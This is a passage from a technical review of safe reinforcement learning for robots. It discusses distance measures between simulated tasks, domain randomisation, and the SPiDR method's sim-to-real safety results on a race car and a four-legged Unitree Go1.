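Physics simulators such as MuJoCo, which computes the half-cheetah's motion, are normally deterministic. In a deterministic simulator, a tiny change in friction moves the robot to a slightly different next state, so the two next-state distributions do not overlap and their total variation distance is 1. Ni and Kamgarpour prove that the covering number C is finite when tasks vary continuously with their parameters, but tasks in a deterministic simulator generally do not vary continuously in this distance.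 If friction has a continuous distribution, no finite set of reference tasks then covers most of it.

Random noise in the motion would make C finite, but the tasks would still have to be extremely similar. If the next position has Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, shifting its mean by a small Δ changes the distribution by about 0.4Δ/σ in total variation, so a radius of 0.00065 allows a shift of only 0.16% of σ. A distance that measures how far apart the next states are would suit robots better.

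### Test tasks from the training distribution

Khattar and colleagues bound only an average over the tasks that arrive, so they do not assume a fixed distribution of tasks. They expect real tasks to have low similarity. Meta-SRL did best on such tasks in the experiments, even though the guaranteed benefit is smallest for them.

Ni and Kamgarpour assume that the test task comes from the training distribution and leave other cases to future work. In robotics, that distribution usually comes from *domain randomisation*, where designers train a policy in many simulators with different physics. Ni and Kamgarpour note that, for robot hands, designers often draw the physical properties from uniform, log-uniform or truncated Gaussian distributions. They add that training offers little benefit for uniform distributions over many parameters, because C is then very large.

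A real robot is not drawn from a distribution of simulators. Even if its friction lies within the simulated range, its motors or joints may behave in ways that none of the simulators model.

*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trained policies entirely in simulation for a remote-controlled race car and the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation met the cost limit in simulation but greatly exceeded it on both real machines. The car also earned less reward than with the safer method below, because it often overshot its target.

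As and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. Ordinary randomisation limits the average cost over all simulators, so low costs in some can hide high costs in others. All the simulators may also differ from the real machine. They prove that the real expected cost is at most the average simulated cost plus

γL_C/(1 − γ) × the average Wasserstein distance.

The Wasserstein distance is how far, on average, the simulated next states would have to move to match the real ones. L_C measures how quickly expected future cost changes with the state. For γ = 0.99, L_C = 1 and a distance of 0.001, the added term is 0.099, so the simulated cost must be at most about 0.2 to guarantee a real cost of at most 0.3. Unlike total variation, the Wasserstein distance is small when two deterministic simulators give nearly the same result.

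Their method, SPiDR, builds this safety allowance into the training costs:

1. At each simulated step, it predicts the next state under several other randomly drawn physics settings.
2. It adds a penalty to the cost, in proportion to how much the predictions vary.
3. It trains the policy on these higher costs with an ordinary constrained method, such as CRPO.

The policy learns to avoid situations where the simulators disagree. In an example with the four-legged robot, disagreement was highest when the robot stumbled or flipped over, and such states have little weight in D².

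SPiDR's policies met the limits on both the real car and the real Go1. On the Go1, they completed every trial without a fall, whereas RAMU, a competing method for robust safe learning, followed its commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest. SPiDR's reward on the Go1 was close to that of ordinary randomisation. But each policy had only five trials on the car and ten on the Go1, so the tests could easily have missed rare failures.

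In simulation, As and colleagues also ran six tasks from three benchmark collections, RWRL, Safety Gym and RaceCar, with different physics in training and testing. Ordinary randomisation broke the limit on all six tasks, while SPiDR broke it on none. These tests drop the assumption that training and test conditions match, but they vary less than the tasks of Khattar and colleagues because only the physics changes and the states, actions, rewards and costs stay the same.

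SPiDR's guarantee assumes that the penalty is at least as large as the effect of the mismatch between simulation and reality. Simulated data alone cannot confirm this, because if every simulator omits the same effect, their predictions may agree and make the penalty too small. The result on the simulated race car is somewhat reassuring, since the training simulator lacked effects that were present in the test and SPiDR was still the only one of four methods to meet the limit.

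Ni and Kamgarpour cite SPiDR, which does not learn from the real machine, as one way to find their agent's safe starting policy. Their own method may stay safe outside the training distribution, although they don't claim this, because the formulas that raise the candidate policy's share of the mixture use margins that the agent has checked in real attempts. If the starting policy is safe on the real task and the task doesn't change, the safety argument for later mixtures seems to hold even when no reference task is close.

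The agent might still learn little. With γ = 0.9, a radius of 0.0001 and enough attempts to rule out chance, the permitted error in a recorded reward or cost is about 0.02 on totals of up to 10. If the simulator's predictions for the safe policy are off by more than that for every reference task, the agent can discard all its candidates. It would then need a method that updates its predictions from real data. For future work, As and colleagues propose a related approach that combines policies trained in simulation with safe exploration on the real system.
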